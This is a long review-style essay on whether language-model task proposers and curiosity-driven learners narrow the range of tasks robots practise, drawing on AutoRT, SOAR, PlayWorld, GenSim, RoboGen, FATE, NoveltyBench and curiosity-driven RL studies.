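Their own proposal, an idealized agent called Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. The guarantee assumes that the agent's list of possible mentor behaviors includes the real one and that the agent gives little weight to the very distant future. It also relies on the mentor not to cause the disaster. Teleoperation is somewhat similar, since the person at the controls can decline a task.

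Cohen and colleagues also consider a simpler scheme, in which the agent explores on its own and the mentor blocks dangerous actions. They think this scheme is better than their own when the mentor can recognize danger. But they argue that in a complicated environment, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because the sequence is unfamiliar, and so may not recognize the danger when the agent begins it.

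## Records from robots run by language-model proposers

The formal models of drift apply only to systems whose results affect what they try next, and most robots directed by language models so far do not work that way. AutoRT's proposer receives a description of the scene and a set of rules, but no record of what the robots have tried or how it went. The robots' results can affect its proposals only by changing what the camera sees. If the robots still practice a narrow range of tasks, the cause must be the model's tendencies, the executors' limits, the surroundings or a decision by the team.

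### What the executors could do

Ahn and colleagues used 53 robots in four buildings over seven months, with a little over 20 running at the busiest time. The robots recorded about 77,300 episodes, each a single attempt at one task.

| Executor | What it can do | Episodes | Share | Success rate | Successes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted routine | Pick up one object | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% | 15,400 |
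| Teleoperation | Whatever a person can do with one arm | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | Pick, move, open, close, knock over, set upright | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 44 |

The scripted routine finds the named object with the camera, lowers the gripper, closes it, lifts and stops. It has no code for opening a drawer or wiping a table, so almost 95% of the fleet's practice was picking, regardless of what tasks the language model proposed.

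Staffing explains most of this. One person watched several robots, up to eight if they were stationary, but could operate only one at a time. With four robots per person, teleoperation can fill at most a quarter of the robots' working time, and the other three robots need something they can do alone. Ahn and colleagues gave teleoperation priority, even if that meant helping the autonomous robots less often. Teleoperation's share of episodes was still far below a quarter, probably in part because a person takes longer to do a delicate task than the script takes to do one grab.

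RT-2 could have added some variety to the autonomous motions, since it can open and close things without a person. It succeeded less than 5% of the time, because the offices and objects were unlike its training data and the robots also had to drive around. The team then ran it less, which narrowed the range of autonomous motions on the basis of success rates, much as a success-driven selection rule would. This wasn't drift, though, because people made the decision deliberately.

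Keeping only the successes would have widened the range of AutoRT's data, whereas it narrowed the data of the robot that kept its successful picks. Teleoperation supplied 4% of AutoRT's episodes but about 14% of its successes, because success depended mostly on who or what controlled the arm.

The many scripted picks may have had some value. Ahn and colleagues retrained an older robot policy, RT-1, on AutoRT's data and tested it on picking objects from a desk, a low table and the floor. It succeeded in three of 24 attempts, after failing all 24 before retraining. A version retrained only on the teleoperated episodes again failed all 24, which the team takes as a sign that the autonomous data can help. The evidence is weak, because if the two retrained versions were equally good, all three successes would still come from the same version about one time in four.

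The dataset also contains more than 6,650 different instructions, but at least 2,650 of them must belong to scripted picks, which can differ only in the object's name. The teleoperated and RT-2 episodes number only 3,996 together, so they can account for at most that many instructions.

Ahn and colleagues' measure of variety in language has the same weakness. They convert each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the distances between the lists. AutoRT scores 1.10 or 1.14, depending on which vision-language model describes the scene. The hand-written tasks of RT-1 score 1.07, and the maximum is 1.41. "Pick banana" and "pick stapler" are some distance apart by this measure, although the arm does the same thing for both. The team also plotted the paths of the robots' arms, which varied far more under teleoperation than under the script.

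### What the model proposes when it has a choice

AutoRT has a separate prompt for each executor. For the scripted routine, the language model receives a list of objects without the room description and must propose three picking tasks. For RT-2, it must propose ten tasks that follow seven sentence patterns, such as "move x near y" and "place x upright". The prompt also includes some common-sense facts, such as that the robot can open a drawer but not an apple.

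The prompt for teleoperation is the only one that leaves the kind of motion open. It calls for ten tasks and rules out "boring pick and place" and moving objects near each other. Its example of a good task is putting a key into a lock. Ahn and colleagues expected variety of motion to become the next bottleneck in robot learning, and teleoperation gave them their most varied motions.

They print 20 tasks that the model wrote with this prompt. Seventeen consist of picking something up or moving it somewhere, such as "Pick up the stapler" and "Put the pear into the cup". The other three are opening a drawer, opening a box of tissues and closing another box. At least two tasks, "Move orange near paper" and "Move the backpack next to the chair", are exactly what the prompt forbids. None is nearly as delicate as the key and the lock.

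These samples can't be used to estimate a rate, because Ahn and colleagues chose them to compare two vision-language models, one of which describes objects in more detail, without regard to motion. On AutoRT's project page, they picked four other tasks to show the model's creativity: arranging cups in a circle, fluffing pillows, counting the objects on a table and stacking boxes. Two of those are still pick-and-place, though with a more interesting goal. They also checked 259 proposals from 64 scenes by hand, but sorted them only by whether they were safe and feasible.

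The narrow range of tasks probably comes from both the rules and the model. In an office, AutoRT's robot constitution rules out cutting, typing, plugging things in and unscrewing a bottle cap. Many of the remaining tasks involve light objects that the robot can pick up and move. Running the teleoperation prompt with and without the rules, and counting the kinds of motion each time, would be a fair test of the model's own tendencies.

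The split between model and rules, whatever it was, had little effect on the total, because the prompt that left the motion open covered 4% of the episodes. Even if all of those tasks had been as inventive as the team hoped, the fleet would still have spent about 95% of its episodes on scripted picking.

Ahn and colleagues also tested the model with the line about what the user wanted removed. This resembles normal running, since the team left that line at "N/A" unless it had a particular aim. The paper prints ten of the resulting tasks. The five for a table with plants involve only lifting or moving a plant, a planter, a glass or a bottle. For a messy desk, the model suggested moving a toy from the table to the desk, moving it from the desk to the table, moving it to some other place, moving a cord to the other side of the table, and arranging the cord and a cable neatly.

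The two opposite toy tasks could keep a robot busy all night, and every attempt would look like useful work.

Stating a purpose in the prompt changed the tasks the model proposed. When the prompt was about gardening, the model suggested pouring water into the planter and removing dead leaves. When the prompt was about cleaning up the mess, it suggested putting the toy in a storage bin and the glass in the dishwasher. The share of tasks relevant to the user's aim rose from 28% to 61%. The number of feasible tasks fell from 62 to 58 out of 75, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the more purposeful tasks, such as unplugging a cable from the electronics on the desk, also conflicted with the rules. So the model can propose less trivial tasks when given a purpose, at least for one round of proposals in five scenes.

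Lee, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, attribute part of the problem to a lack of memory. Without a record of the object arrangements it has already produced, they say, a vision-language model often makes redundant proposals with little variety. They give this as the reason for their design. Their system stores each past arrangement as a small graph of objects and relations, such as a block on a tray with a cup nearby. Before each proposal, it retrieves the stored graphs most like the current scene, and the model has to propose an arrangement that isn't among them. Another call to the model checks whether the plan is physically possible and stable.

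In simulated and real tabletop scenes, the system visited states with 4.1 to 7.8 times the entropy that standard curiosity methods reached, and its scenes were 82% to 122% as varied as those expert humans produced. But its tools only move objects, by placing one relative to another, placing one at a grid position, or clearing objects out of the way. Memory widened the range of arrangements, while the executor limited the robot to pick-and-place motions. So whether the curriculum counts as diverse depends on whether a study measures arrangements or motions. Zhang and colleagues also give their proposer a memory, which covers failed attempts and learned skills.

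### Where the robots went and what they saw

AutoRT's proposer can only suggest tasks involving what is in front of the robot, so the system chooses where to drive before it chooses a task. A map of each building stores numerical descriptions of the things in it and their positions. Ahn and colleagues compared every place on the map with a list of about 70 object names from earlier projects. The list includes many names for cans, chip bags, cups and snack jars, along with fixtures such as a sink and a trash can. It also includes "human", although the rules forbid tasks with people.

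The system averages the numerical descriptions of all these names and scores each place from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the average. It then draws a destination at random, with probability proportional to its score, so a place that scores 0.9 is three times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.3. An adjustable exponent on the scores can strengthen this preference. With an exponent of 3, the first place would be 27 times as likely as the second. The team left the exponent at 1 to keep the destinations varied.

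Ahn and colleagues say they aimed to bias the robots toward easier tasks. They compiled the list once and never tested a different one, so nobody knows how much it mattered. The main text of their paper describes the odds as proportional to distance from the average, which would favor unfamiliar places, but the formula in the appendix favors similarity, which fits the stated aim.

So a preference for familiar objects can enter a curriculum before any language model is involved. Someone who audited only the proposals would probably attribute the many chip bags and cans to the model. The robots' images were still more varied than RT-1's, whichever executor was in control, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to the range of environments. The fresh objects that the team supplied each day also helped counter the bias.

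### Task lists that people wrote

The vision-language model in SOAR couldn't tell which tasks were within the arm's reach, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a fixed list of tasks for each scene and used the model only to check which ones made sense at the moment. GPT-4 turned each task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the green block is in the brown bowl, and the vision-language model answered it from the camera image. If the answer was no, the task counted as feasible, which meant only that it wasn't already done. When the model found no feasible task, the system had the robot attempt a random one, which usually disturbed the scene enough for the next check to work.

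SOAR's main experiments covered ten scenes: eight for pick-and-place, one with a drawer and one with a cloth. The scenes' task lists hold 36 tasks in all. In 28 of them the robot puts an object into or onto a container or removes it, in four it moves a marker or a spoon to the left or right, and in four it opens or closes the drawer or folds or unfolds the cloth. Every task has an opposite on the same list, so the robots could work for about 120 hours in total without anyone resetting the scenes.

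The successes are even more concentrated than the task lists. The pick-and-place scenes produced 84% of the roughly 4,700 successes. One scene with a green block, a red fruit and a wooden bowl produced 2,056, or 44% of the total, while a scene with a mushroom and a blue bowl produced 46. SOAR's selection formula favors tasks with few attempts, but it compares only the tasks on one scene's list, so it can't correct an imbalance between scenes. The counts don't show whether the block scene was easier or ran for longer. They are also rough, because a vision-language model judged the outcomes. Zhou and colleagues checked 546 attempts by hand and found that only 63% of those the model had marked as successes had actually succeeded.

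The narrow lists achieved the team's goal of making the robots better at a few known tasks in new surroundings. The robots' average success rate in the ten scenes rose from 28% to 57% after retraining on each scene's own data.

*RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) narrows the choice further. The system, from the Chinese robotics company AgiBot, pairs each task with its reverse. When a user asks for data on putting a make-up primer into a drawer, the robot puts it in, takes it out and starts again. The robot succeeded at the reverse step in 72% to 86% of 50 attempts on each of four items, and the system can call a person when its own recovery fails. Li and colleagues report that it reduced the human time required by 53.7%. The user chose both tasks, but a log of such a run would show them alternating for hours, which would look like complete collapse.

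Robots that are better at carrying out tasks have not yet been given more freedom to choose them. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA-led system in which a coding agent writes a control program for the robot, studies recordings of what went wrong and repairs the program. The system saves repairs that work in a shared library. A coordinating agent picks the next task, for example one that would fill a gap in the library, from a list of benchmark tasks that people supplied. It therefore controls the order of the tasks but not the mix. Low-scoring tasks can get one more run at the end, because an early failure may only mean that the library was still small.

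In ASPIRE, Lu and colleagues found another kind of repetition, where an agent repairing its own program can get stuck patching the same failed strategy. They therefore have it write several different programs in each round and build on the best. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system succeeded in 99% of attempts on 80 simulated tasks, and in another test it solved a Rubik's Cube with two physical arms. An executor like that would remove much of the limit that kept AutoRT's fleet to picking, so the habits of a proposer connected to it would have far more effect on what the robots practice.

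Much of the work on open-ended task proposals is still done in simulation. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, treats robots that propose their own tasks as the most autonomous form of self-improvement. Its main example, RoboGen, builds its tasks in a simulator.

### Rewording in unattended play

PlayWorld comes closer to letting a physical robot choose its tasks freely. Its arm worked unattended for up to eight hours at a time. Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of data with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy polar bear, a block with a cube, and a towel. Before each attempt, a vision-language model wrote a short instruction based on what was on the table.

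The prompt suggests four patterns, all of which put one object on or near another or take it away. It also encourages the model to vary the verbs and nouns, for example by writing "move" for "put" or "object" for "block". The resulting instructions include "Put the carrot in the white bowl" and "Slide the carrot near the beige container". The prompt doesn't list earlier tasks, so the model can't deliberately avoid repeating them.

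If the executor were reliable, such rewording would only make repeated tasks look different. PlayWorld's executor, a general-purpose learned policy, handles plain commands well, but an unusual verb or description can change how the arm moves. Yin and colleagues deliberately used this weakness to produce missed grasps, slips and collisions. They wanted these failures because they were training a video model to predict what happens when a robot acts, and a model that has seen only successes tends to predict success.

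The play data was more varied than the human demonstrations. When the team plotted images by similarity, those from a sample of the play data spread widely, while those from the demonstrations clustered around successful attempts. The team also trained one video model on six hours of play and another on six hours of demonstrations. On clips of successful actions, their prediction errors were about the same, at 0.082 for play and 0.084 for demonstrations. On clips of objects sliding, the model trained on play had the lower error, at 0.077 against 0.090.

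Yin and colleagues found that most of the data consists of very similar transitions, or steps from one moment to the next, with a long tail of rare and varied ones. The most common are the arm moving through empty space and steady contact with an object. This differs from collapse in the tasks, because an arm reaching for a carrot looks much like an arm reaching for a block, so a log of a hundred different tasks could still consist mostly of reaching. They don't give a percentage for the similar transitions. They do acknowledge a problem closer to task collapse, which is that whole attempts can be redundant because nothing steers the robot toward interactions it has rarely had.

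They considered having the robot pursue whatever the video model was least sure about. They found this hard to do reliably, since the video model would need constant updating and its uncertainty is an unstable guide. Instead, they rebalanced the data during training, sorting it into five groups by how far each clip was from a successful demonstration. The closest group supplied half of the training examples at the start and a tenth by the end, when the two most distant groups supplied a quarter each. The gains over ordinary training on the same 30 hours were small, and predictions of missed grasps got slightly worse. Rebalancing also can't recover the hours the robot spent on near-copies.

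### Task mix over time

None of these records measures drift directly. That would require letting a language model choose tasks freely for many hours, with the prompt, room and executors unchanged, and counting the kinds of task it proposed as the run went on.

AutoRT ran for seven months, long enough for drift to appear, and Ahn and colleagues plot the number of different instructions over that time. But their count treats every new object name as a new instruction. People also kept changing the objects and the odds of choosing each executor, so a shift in the mix of instructions could have several explanations. SOAR, RoboClaw and ASPIRE could not have drifted to tasks outside their lists. PlayWorld's proposer had more freedom, but Yin and colleagues analyze PlayWorld's images and movements and don't count the instructions by kind.

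Tether has the closest thing to such a record, a running count of successes on each of its six tasks over about 26 hours of play. The final counts range from 141 to 202 per task, and an even split would have given 181. They stayed this close because each additional success makes a task about 2.7 times less likely to be the next target, relative to the others, so the robot nearly always aims for the task with the fewest successes. The remaining differences probably arise because the robot sometimes has to do one task to set up another. To practice taking the bowl off the shelf, it may first have to put the bowl there, which counts as a success on a different task. If the bowl then falls off the shelf, the robot has to put it back before it can try again.

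The record therefore shows that a counting rule can keep a short, fixed list of targets roughly in balance for a day on real hardware. It can't show what a language model would have chosen, because the rule picked every target and the model only planned the steps to reach it.

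## Audits of the tasks language models write

Researchers can isolate a proposer's habits by examining its task list before any robot attempts the tasks. They have mostly done this with simulated tasks, where the language model writes the instruction, the scene and often the code. They have checked how much the tasks differ from one another and how many a robot could physically do.

### Fifty sentences, one motion

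It is easier to count the tasks on a list than to decide what makes two of them different. Suppose a proposer has ten small objects and five containers in view. Pairing every object with every container gives fifty tasks, such as "put the lemon in the bowl", "tuck the sponge into the basket" and "return the marker to the tray". Each has a different result, but the arm makes the same motion in all fifty. It reaches down over an object, closes the gripper, lifts, moves across and lets go, and only the start and end points change.

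Similar wording can also hide variety. "Open the jar" and "open the drawer" differ by one word, but the robot has to twist the jar's lid and pull the drawer. A measure of variety based on text can therefore be too high or too low.

### Scoring words and movement separately

*On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* scores both kinds of variety for three generators of simulated tasks: GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA. Its text score is based on how similar the task descriptions are in meaning, and a higher score means more variety. BBSEA scored highest on this measure. GenSim scored low because it only handles tabletop pick-and-place tasks. RoboGen supports many types of task and complicated scenes but still scored below BBSEA, partly because some of its descriptions are vague. RoboGen's ground-level tasks scored 0.78, 0.65, 0.24 and 0.24 on four versions of the measure, so text scores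 can be compared only if they use the same version.

To measure variety in movement, the evaluation trains a world model, which learns from recordings to predict what happens next. The model makes few errors even with little data if the recordings are nearly identical, but if they are varied, its error starts high and keeps falling as it gets more data. For RoboGen's table-top tasks, the error fell from 16.2 to 10.9 to 6.4 as the data increased.

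The fall in RoboGen's text score looks like a sign of variety, but its prediction errors are low overall. According to the evaluation, this is due to a design choice that starts every attempt at a given RoboGen task from the same arrangement of objects, which makes the recordings easy to predict however unusual the task is. The two scores' disagreement about RoboGen therefore has little to do with its choice of tasks, because vague wording lowers the text score and identical starting positions lower the movement score.

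The movement score is still the more useful warning for anyone training a robot, because the robot learns from the recordings, not the descriptions. But like a curiosity reward based on surprise, the score can be high when movements are merely random, so a list of messy tasks could score as varied.

### What GenSim and RoboGen report

*GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to expand a set of ten human-written tasks to 120. The model is given the earlier tasks and has to write one that is sufficiently different. Each task is a short program that places the objects, sets the goal and produces a demonstration. The simulated arm pushes objects or picks and places them, and two gripper positions, a start and an end, specify each step.

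The fifty-sentence problem is part of GenSim's design. Tasks such as "rainbow-pyramid", "cylinder-on-pallet" and "construct-symmetric-block-wall" differ in objects, colors, order and final arrangement, but nearly all of that variety comes from choosing different pairs of positions. Wang and colleagues describe an "interesting balance" of colors, objects and actions across the 120 tasks, and also mention the many pick-and-place actions and many blocks. They list an uneven distribution of tasks as a common problem when the system generates more of them, and acknowledge that they explored only table-top pick-and-place.

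*RoboGen* compares its tasks with GenSim's and with those in four human-designed benchmarks. Self-BLEU measures how many short runs of words a task description shares with the others, embedding similarity measures how close the descriptions are in meaning, and a third measure compares pictures of the simulated scenes. Lower scores on all three mean more variety.

| Task set | Written by | Shared wording (Self-BLEU) | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of scene images |
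|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | Language model | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
| GenSim | Language model | 0.378 | 0.288 | 0.717 |
| Behavior-100 | People | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.389 |
| RLBench | People | 0.317 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
| Meta-World | People | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.517 |
| ManiSkill2 | People | 0.674 | 0.194 | 0.332 |

RoboGen has the lowest number in every column, and GenSim has the highest for meaning and images. A language model's task list can therefore be either more varied or less varied than a human-written benchmark, depending on the system around it. The ranking also depends on the measure. ManiSkill2's descriptions share far more wording than any other set's, but only RoboGen's are less alike in meaning.

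None of the columns measures movement. RoboGen assessed the variety of the robot's actions only by looking at the simulated environments and the learned skills. The later evaluation found this kind of variety the hardest to confirm.

### Tasks that cannot be done

A varied list of tasks is of little use if the robot can't do them. In *FATE*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many generated tasks are feasible in simulation and built a system to repair the rest. They count a task as feasible if its scene makes sense and a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base can carry it out.

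| System | Feasible overall | Valid scene | Executable, given a valid scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 12.6% | 41.5% | 30.4% |
| GenSim-V2 | 29.8% | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| FATE, scene repairs only | 65.4% | 93.8% | 69.7% |
| FATE, all repairs | 92.1% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

FATE repairs each task in two stages. Before the simulation runs, a vision-language model checks whether the objects suit the instruction, whether the robot can reach them, whether any overlap, and whether their sizes match. If it finds a fault, the system can swap, add, remove, move or resize an object, or set a joint such as a door hinge. The simulated robot then attempts the task step by step. When a step fails, the system goes back to the last checkpoint and changes the grasp, path, learning reward or scene. In Wei and colleagues' example, a task to heat food, the system replaced a raw egg with a meal, replanned a failed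 grasp and shrank an object that would not fit.

The system detected 333 failures and repaired 298 of them. It repaired 201 of 215 faults in the scenes, 39 of 42 faults that appeared while the robot was moving, and 58 of 76 cases where the robot failed to learn the step. Wei and colleagues conclude that most infeasible proposals are basically sound but badly set up. The gains depended on the type of task. For opening a sliding window, the feasible share was 20.6% with only scene repair, 41.8% with only execution repair, and about 88% with both.

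FATE's figure of 12.6% applies to this simulator, not to a robot in a real room. The unchecked system starts with objects in default positions and at whatever size their digital files have, so a pot can be smaller than the vegetable that should go in it. Real rooms don't have that problem, and about four in five of the tasks AutoRT's proposer wrote from descriptions of real scenes were feasible. FATE's figure also depends on how well the simulated robot learns, so a better learner would make some "infeasible" tasks feasible.

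Not all of FATE's repairs are possible in the real world. A person could swap or move objects on a real table but couldn't resize a pot, so a real system would have to reject many of the tasks that FATE repairs.

Repair could itself cause drift. Many of FATE's changes make the task easier, such as replacing an egg with a meal, loosening the instruction or choosing a smaller object. Repeated over thousands of tasks, such changes could move a curriculum toward what the robot can already do, even though the proposer started with harder ideas. Wei and colleagues' formal definition of the problem limits how far a repaired task may stray from the original, but they do not report how repair changed the mix of motions or the difficulty.

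They do report how varied the repaired list is. Its 352 tasks score 0.276 for shared wording and 0.158 for similarity of meaning, slightly better than RoboGen's figures. Their figures for GenSim-V2 match those the RoboGen team published for the original GenSim in 2023, to three decimal places on all four measures. They were probably copied from that comparison, so they don't show how varied GenSim-V2's tasks are.

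### Repetition outside robotics

Language models also repeat themselves when no robot or scene limits their choices. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sent 20 models 1,100 prompts that should get different answers from different people. It repeated each prompt ten times per model and counted the distinct answers, treating two as the same if someone who had seen one would gain little from the other. For example, two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

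GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers out of ten on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five printed answers, while eight people named eight different cars. Small models often gave more varied answers than large ones. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters gave 6.74 distinct answers, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion gave 2.49. The counts are approximate because the classifier that sorted the answers agreed with human labels on either 71% or 79% of test pairs (the paper gives both figures).

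NoveltyBench closely matches the case of a robot working at one table, where the scene description hardly changes between cycles and the proposer keeps answering nearly the same prompt. If its results carry over, ten independent requests might produce only two or three different tasks, and a more capable proposer might vary its tasks less. That would be a problem for teams that simply switch to the newest model. A mobile robot has some protection against repetition because each new room changes the prompt.

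Zhang and colleagues tested three remedies on 100 of the prompts. Rewording the prompt and instructing the model to give unique answers helped only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one made the answers of all three models roughly as varied as those of eight human writers. This result supports giving a robot's proposer a memory of past tasks, as Lee and colleagues did. But the test stopped at eight answers, and a robot that runs for weeks needs thousands of tasks.

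Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found repetition across models as well as within them. They gathered 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended questions and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. If the same holds for robot tasks, a fleet that gets its tasks from several companies' models may get less variety than its operators expect.

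Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated texts are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of all same-question pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some real repetition remains after the correction, but much less than the original comparison implied. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated texts as only a reference for the scale.

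The objection applies even more strongly to robots. Tasks for one table share a few nouns and a fixed sentence pattern, so a pair such as "open the cabinet" and "put the bowl in the cabinet" would probably look alike however different the motions are. An audit that compared such a list with random text would find collapse every time. It would be fairer to compare the list with tasks that people propose for the same scene. Neither side of the hivemind dispute made an equivalent comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but discarded them because they suspected that most came from language models.

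They instead labeled the idea in each answer and counted the labels. Of 750 answers about time from 15 recent models, 80.5% used the metaphor of a river. They summarize such a distribution with an effective number of ideas, which would be 3 if three ideas were equally common and falls toward 1 as one idea becomes dominant. The effective number was 1.86 among answers that committed to one metaphor.

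The same statistic works for robot tasks if each task is labeled by its kind of motion. A list of 50 tasks, of which 45 are pick-and-place, three are opening drawers and two are wiping surfaces, has an effective number of about 1.5, however many objects it names. Neither the GenSim paper nor the RoboGen paper reports this figure, although calculating it takes only a task list and someone to label it.

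Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five reworded prompts. The strongest described the model as a poet known for startling images and included instructions to avoid clichés. It more than tripled one measure of the answers' variety, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, although the most common idea became less dominant. A robot team that asks its proposer for creative tasks may likewise get livelier wording but few new motions, as the printed tasks from AutoRT's teleoperation prompt suggest.

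### Proposers in language-model self-play

In self-play, one language model writes problems and the same model or another solves them. Yang and colleagues name "curriculum collapse" as one risk of self-play. Yu and colleagues describe a form it might take, in which the proposer keeps writing tasks from areas the solver has already mastered. Pass rates stay high, so the usual progress reports look healthy even though the solver learns less from each new batch.

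Their own measurements support only part of this account. In their test of 1,000 queries per model, each model covered a different region of meaning when it worked without examples, which suggests that a proposer's habits come from its training. Examples broadened the range in most cases, but it mattered how the system used them. The pool of example instructions had an effective variety of about 20 kinds. Showing the model a few examples and asking for more, or rewriting one example at a time, gave about as much variety as the pool. Drawing on the whole pool gave much more. A robot system that shows its proposer a handful of recent successes is using the narrower, few-example method, and its examples are probably less varied than that pool.

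These figures come from a single batch for each condition, so they describe the proposer's starting point and can't show a loop narrowing over time. Yu and colleagues followed a loop for mathematics, repeatedly training two models on answers the models had labeled themselves. The smaller model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds brought little gain or a loss. They attribute this to errors building up in the models' own labels. A narrowing list of problems could have the same effect, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

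Self-play in mathematics and code also differs from robot practice. Its systems often train the model that proposes tasks, so a bias in the reward can change that model. AutoRT's proposer never learns from the robots' results, so it cannot be changed this way. But a computer can quickly check thousands of mathematical answers, while a robot arm makes one attempt at a time and its success detector makes mistakes. If a robot's practice did narrow, its operators would have much less data with which to notice.

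### What a task list leaves out

An audit of text can't show which tasks the robot would attempt, because that also depends on the executor, the filter and the selection rule. The description may also not match the task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulation code sometimes did something other than what its instruction said. In one case, the program was supposed to place a cylinder on a pallet and then a block, but GPT-4 got the order wrong. Someone reading only the instruction would have missed the error. People who checked GenSim's finished tasks spent about ten seconds on each and passed somewhat more than half.

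Reading a list of tasks also can't show whether the robot would succeed at them. Even after FATE had repaired the scenes and 94% of them were valid, the simulated robot could carry out only 70% of the tasks in the valid scenes. The rest failed for reasons that appear only in motion, such as friction in a sliding window or a grip that slips. The success rate matters for drift because every difficulty-based rule depends on it.

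It is even harder to tell from a list of tasks whether practicing them would teach the robot anything. GenSim's tasks involve few kinds of motion, but policies trained on them did better on physical tasks. Wang and colleagues trained one robot policy on ten human-written tasks and others on larger sets that included tasks written by GPT-4. They adapted each policy with a few real demonstrations and tested it on 12 physical tasks, with ten attempts per task. The policy trained only on human-written tasks succeeded in 47 of 120 attempts, compared with 56 for the policy trained with 50 generated tasks and 75 for the one trained with 70. The physical tasks were also pick-and-place, so the extra practice probably taught the policy to connect words with objects and places, not to move in new ways. Fifty versions of one motion can be a good curriculum for a robot that has to sort blocks, but they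 would be almost useless for one that has to open jars.

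## Records of curiosity-driven learners

AutoRT's and PlayWorld's proposers wrote tasks without a novelty score, so the records of those systems can't show how such a score affects a robot's behavior. Most evidence of that effect comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. These learners have no task proposer. They choose movements many times a second and receive a curiosity reward for novelty or surprise. They aren't limited to activities that a person might write down, so the effect of the reward is easier to see. Most of them played video games or controlled simulated robots, so crashes damaged no equipment.

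### A simulated arm and two cubes

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained a simulated JACO, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, for 100,000 episodes of 20 seconds each. The arm worked in a slant-walled bin containing a red cube and a blue cube. A separate network learned to predict how each movement would affect the arm and the cubes, and the arm's only reward was that network's prediction error. As the network got better at predicting one kind of behavior, the reward for it shrank and the arm switched to another.

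| Episodes | Hours of motion | What the simulated arm did |
|---|---|---|
| Early on | | Pushed both cubes around, then used the slanted walls to pick them up |
| About 15,000 | 83 | Settled on the red cube and first lifted it for sustained periods |
| About 25,000 | 139 | Picked up a cube reliably without using the walls |
| About 40,000 | 222 | Carried cubes out of the workspace and moved them over long distances |
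| About 70,000 | 389 | Balanced cubes on their edges and corners |
| About 80,000 | 444 | Began trying to move both cubes at once |

The arm's behavior became more difficult over time rather than drifting toward easy tasks, and it avoided extreme motions such as spinning, which earlier researchers had seen in curious agents. However, it narrowed its choice of objects. Groth and colleagues suspect that lifting the red cube reinforced the habit of handling it, because the cube's height was a new source of error for the prediction network.

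Carrying cubes out of the workspace would cause the most trouble on a real table. The prediction network had presumably been trained on few examples of cubes out there, so its errors were large and the reward was high. A simulator can put a lost cube back for the next episode, but a physical arm that drops one out of reach has to wait for a person to retrieve it.

Most physical runs are too short to reach that stage. Tether's 26 hours would cover about 4,700 of these episodes, far fewer than the simulated arm needed before it first kept a cube lifted for long. A physical arm learning at the same pace would need nine days of continuous motion before it started carrying cubes away. A robot that begins with a trained policy and a language model skips the early stages, so the timeline is no guide to when it would start carrying cubes away.

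The timeline describes one run, which Groth and colleagues interpreted by watching, although they say that varied, recognizable behaviors emerged consistently. They also found that behaviors the arm later abandoned could help a new learner. They saved a copy of the controller every 100 episodes and gave five randomly chosen copies to a learner that had to lift the red cube. Copies from between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped it learn about as fast as a sequence of practice rewards that people had designed.

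In the same study, a simulated OP3 humanoid learned under a rule that ended the episode when its hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. Ending early reduced the reward it could earn, so it spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. At around 40,000 episodes it learned to catch itself when it fell backward, and from this it developed a way to sit down without breaking the rule. The limit prevented falls but still let the robot explore movements close to falling.

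### Staying close to danger in a video game

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained agents to play Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles. The agents earned the game's points plus a novelty bonus. A fixed network with random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. The correct numbers for each screen never change, so the bonus avoids most of the noisy-television problem. The best agents often reached 22 of the 24 rooms.

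Once an agent had collected all the points it reliably could, it often settled into playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in the game Pitfall! and suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so they are rare in the agent's experience and stay novel for longer.

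They offer this only as a possible explanation, and they didn't test it or count how often the behavior occurred. Their record of the bonus during one game is consistent with the explanation. Of the moments they marked, eight were narrow escapes from enemies and four were lost lives.

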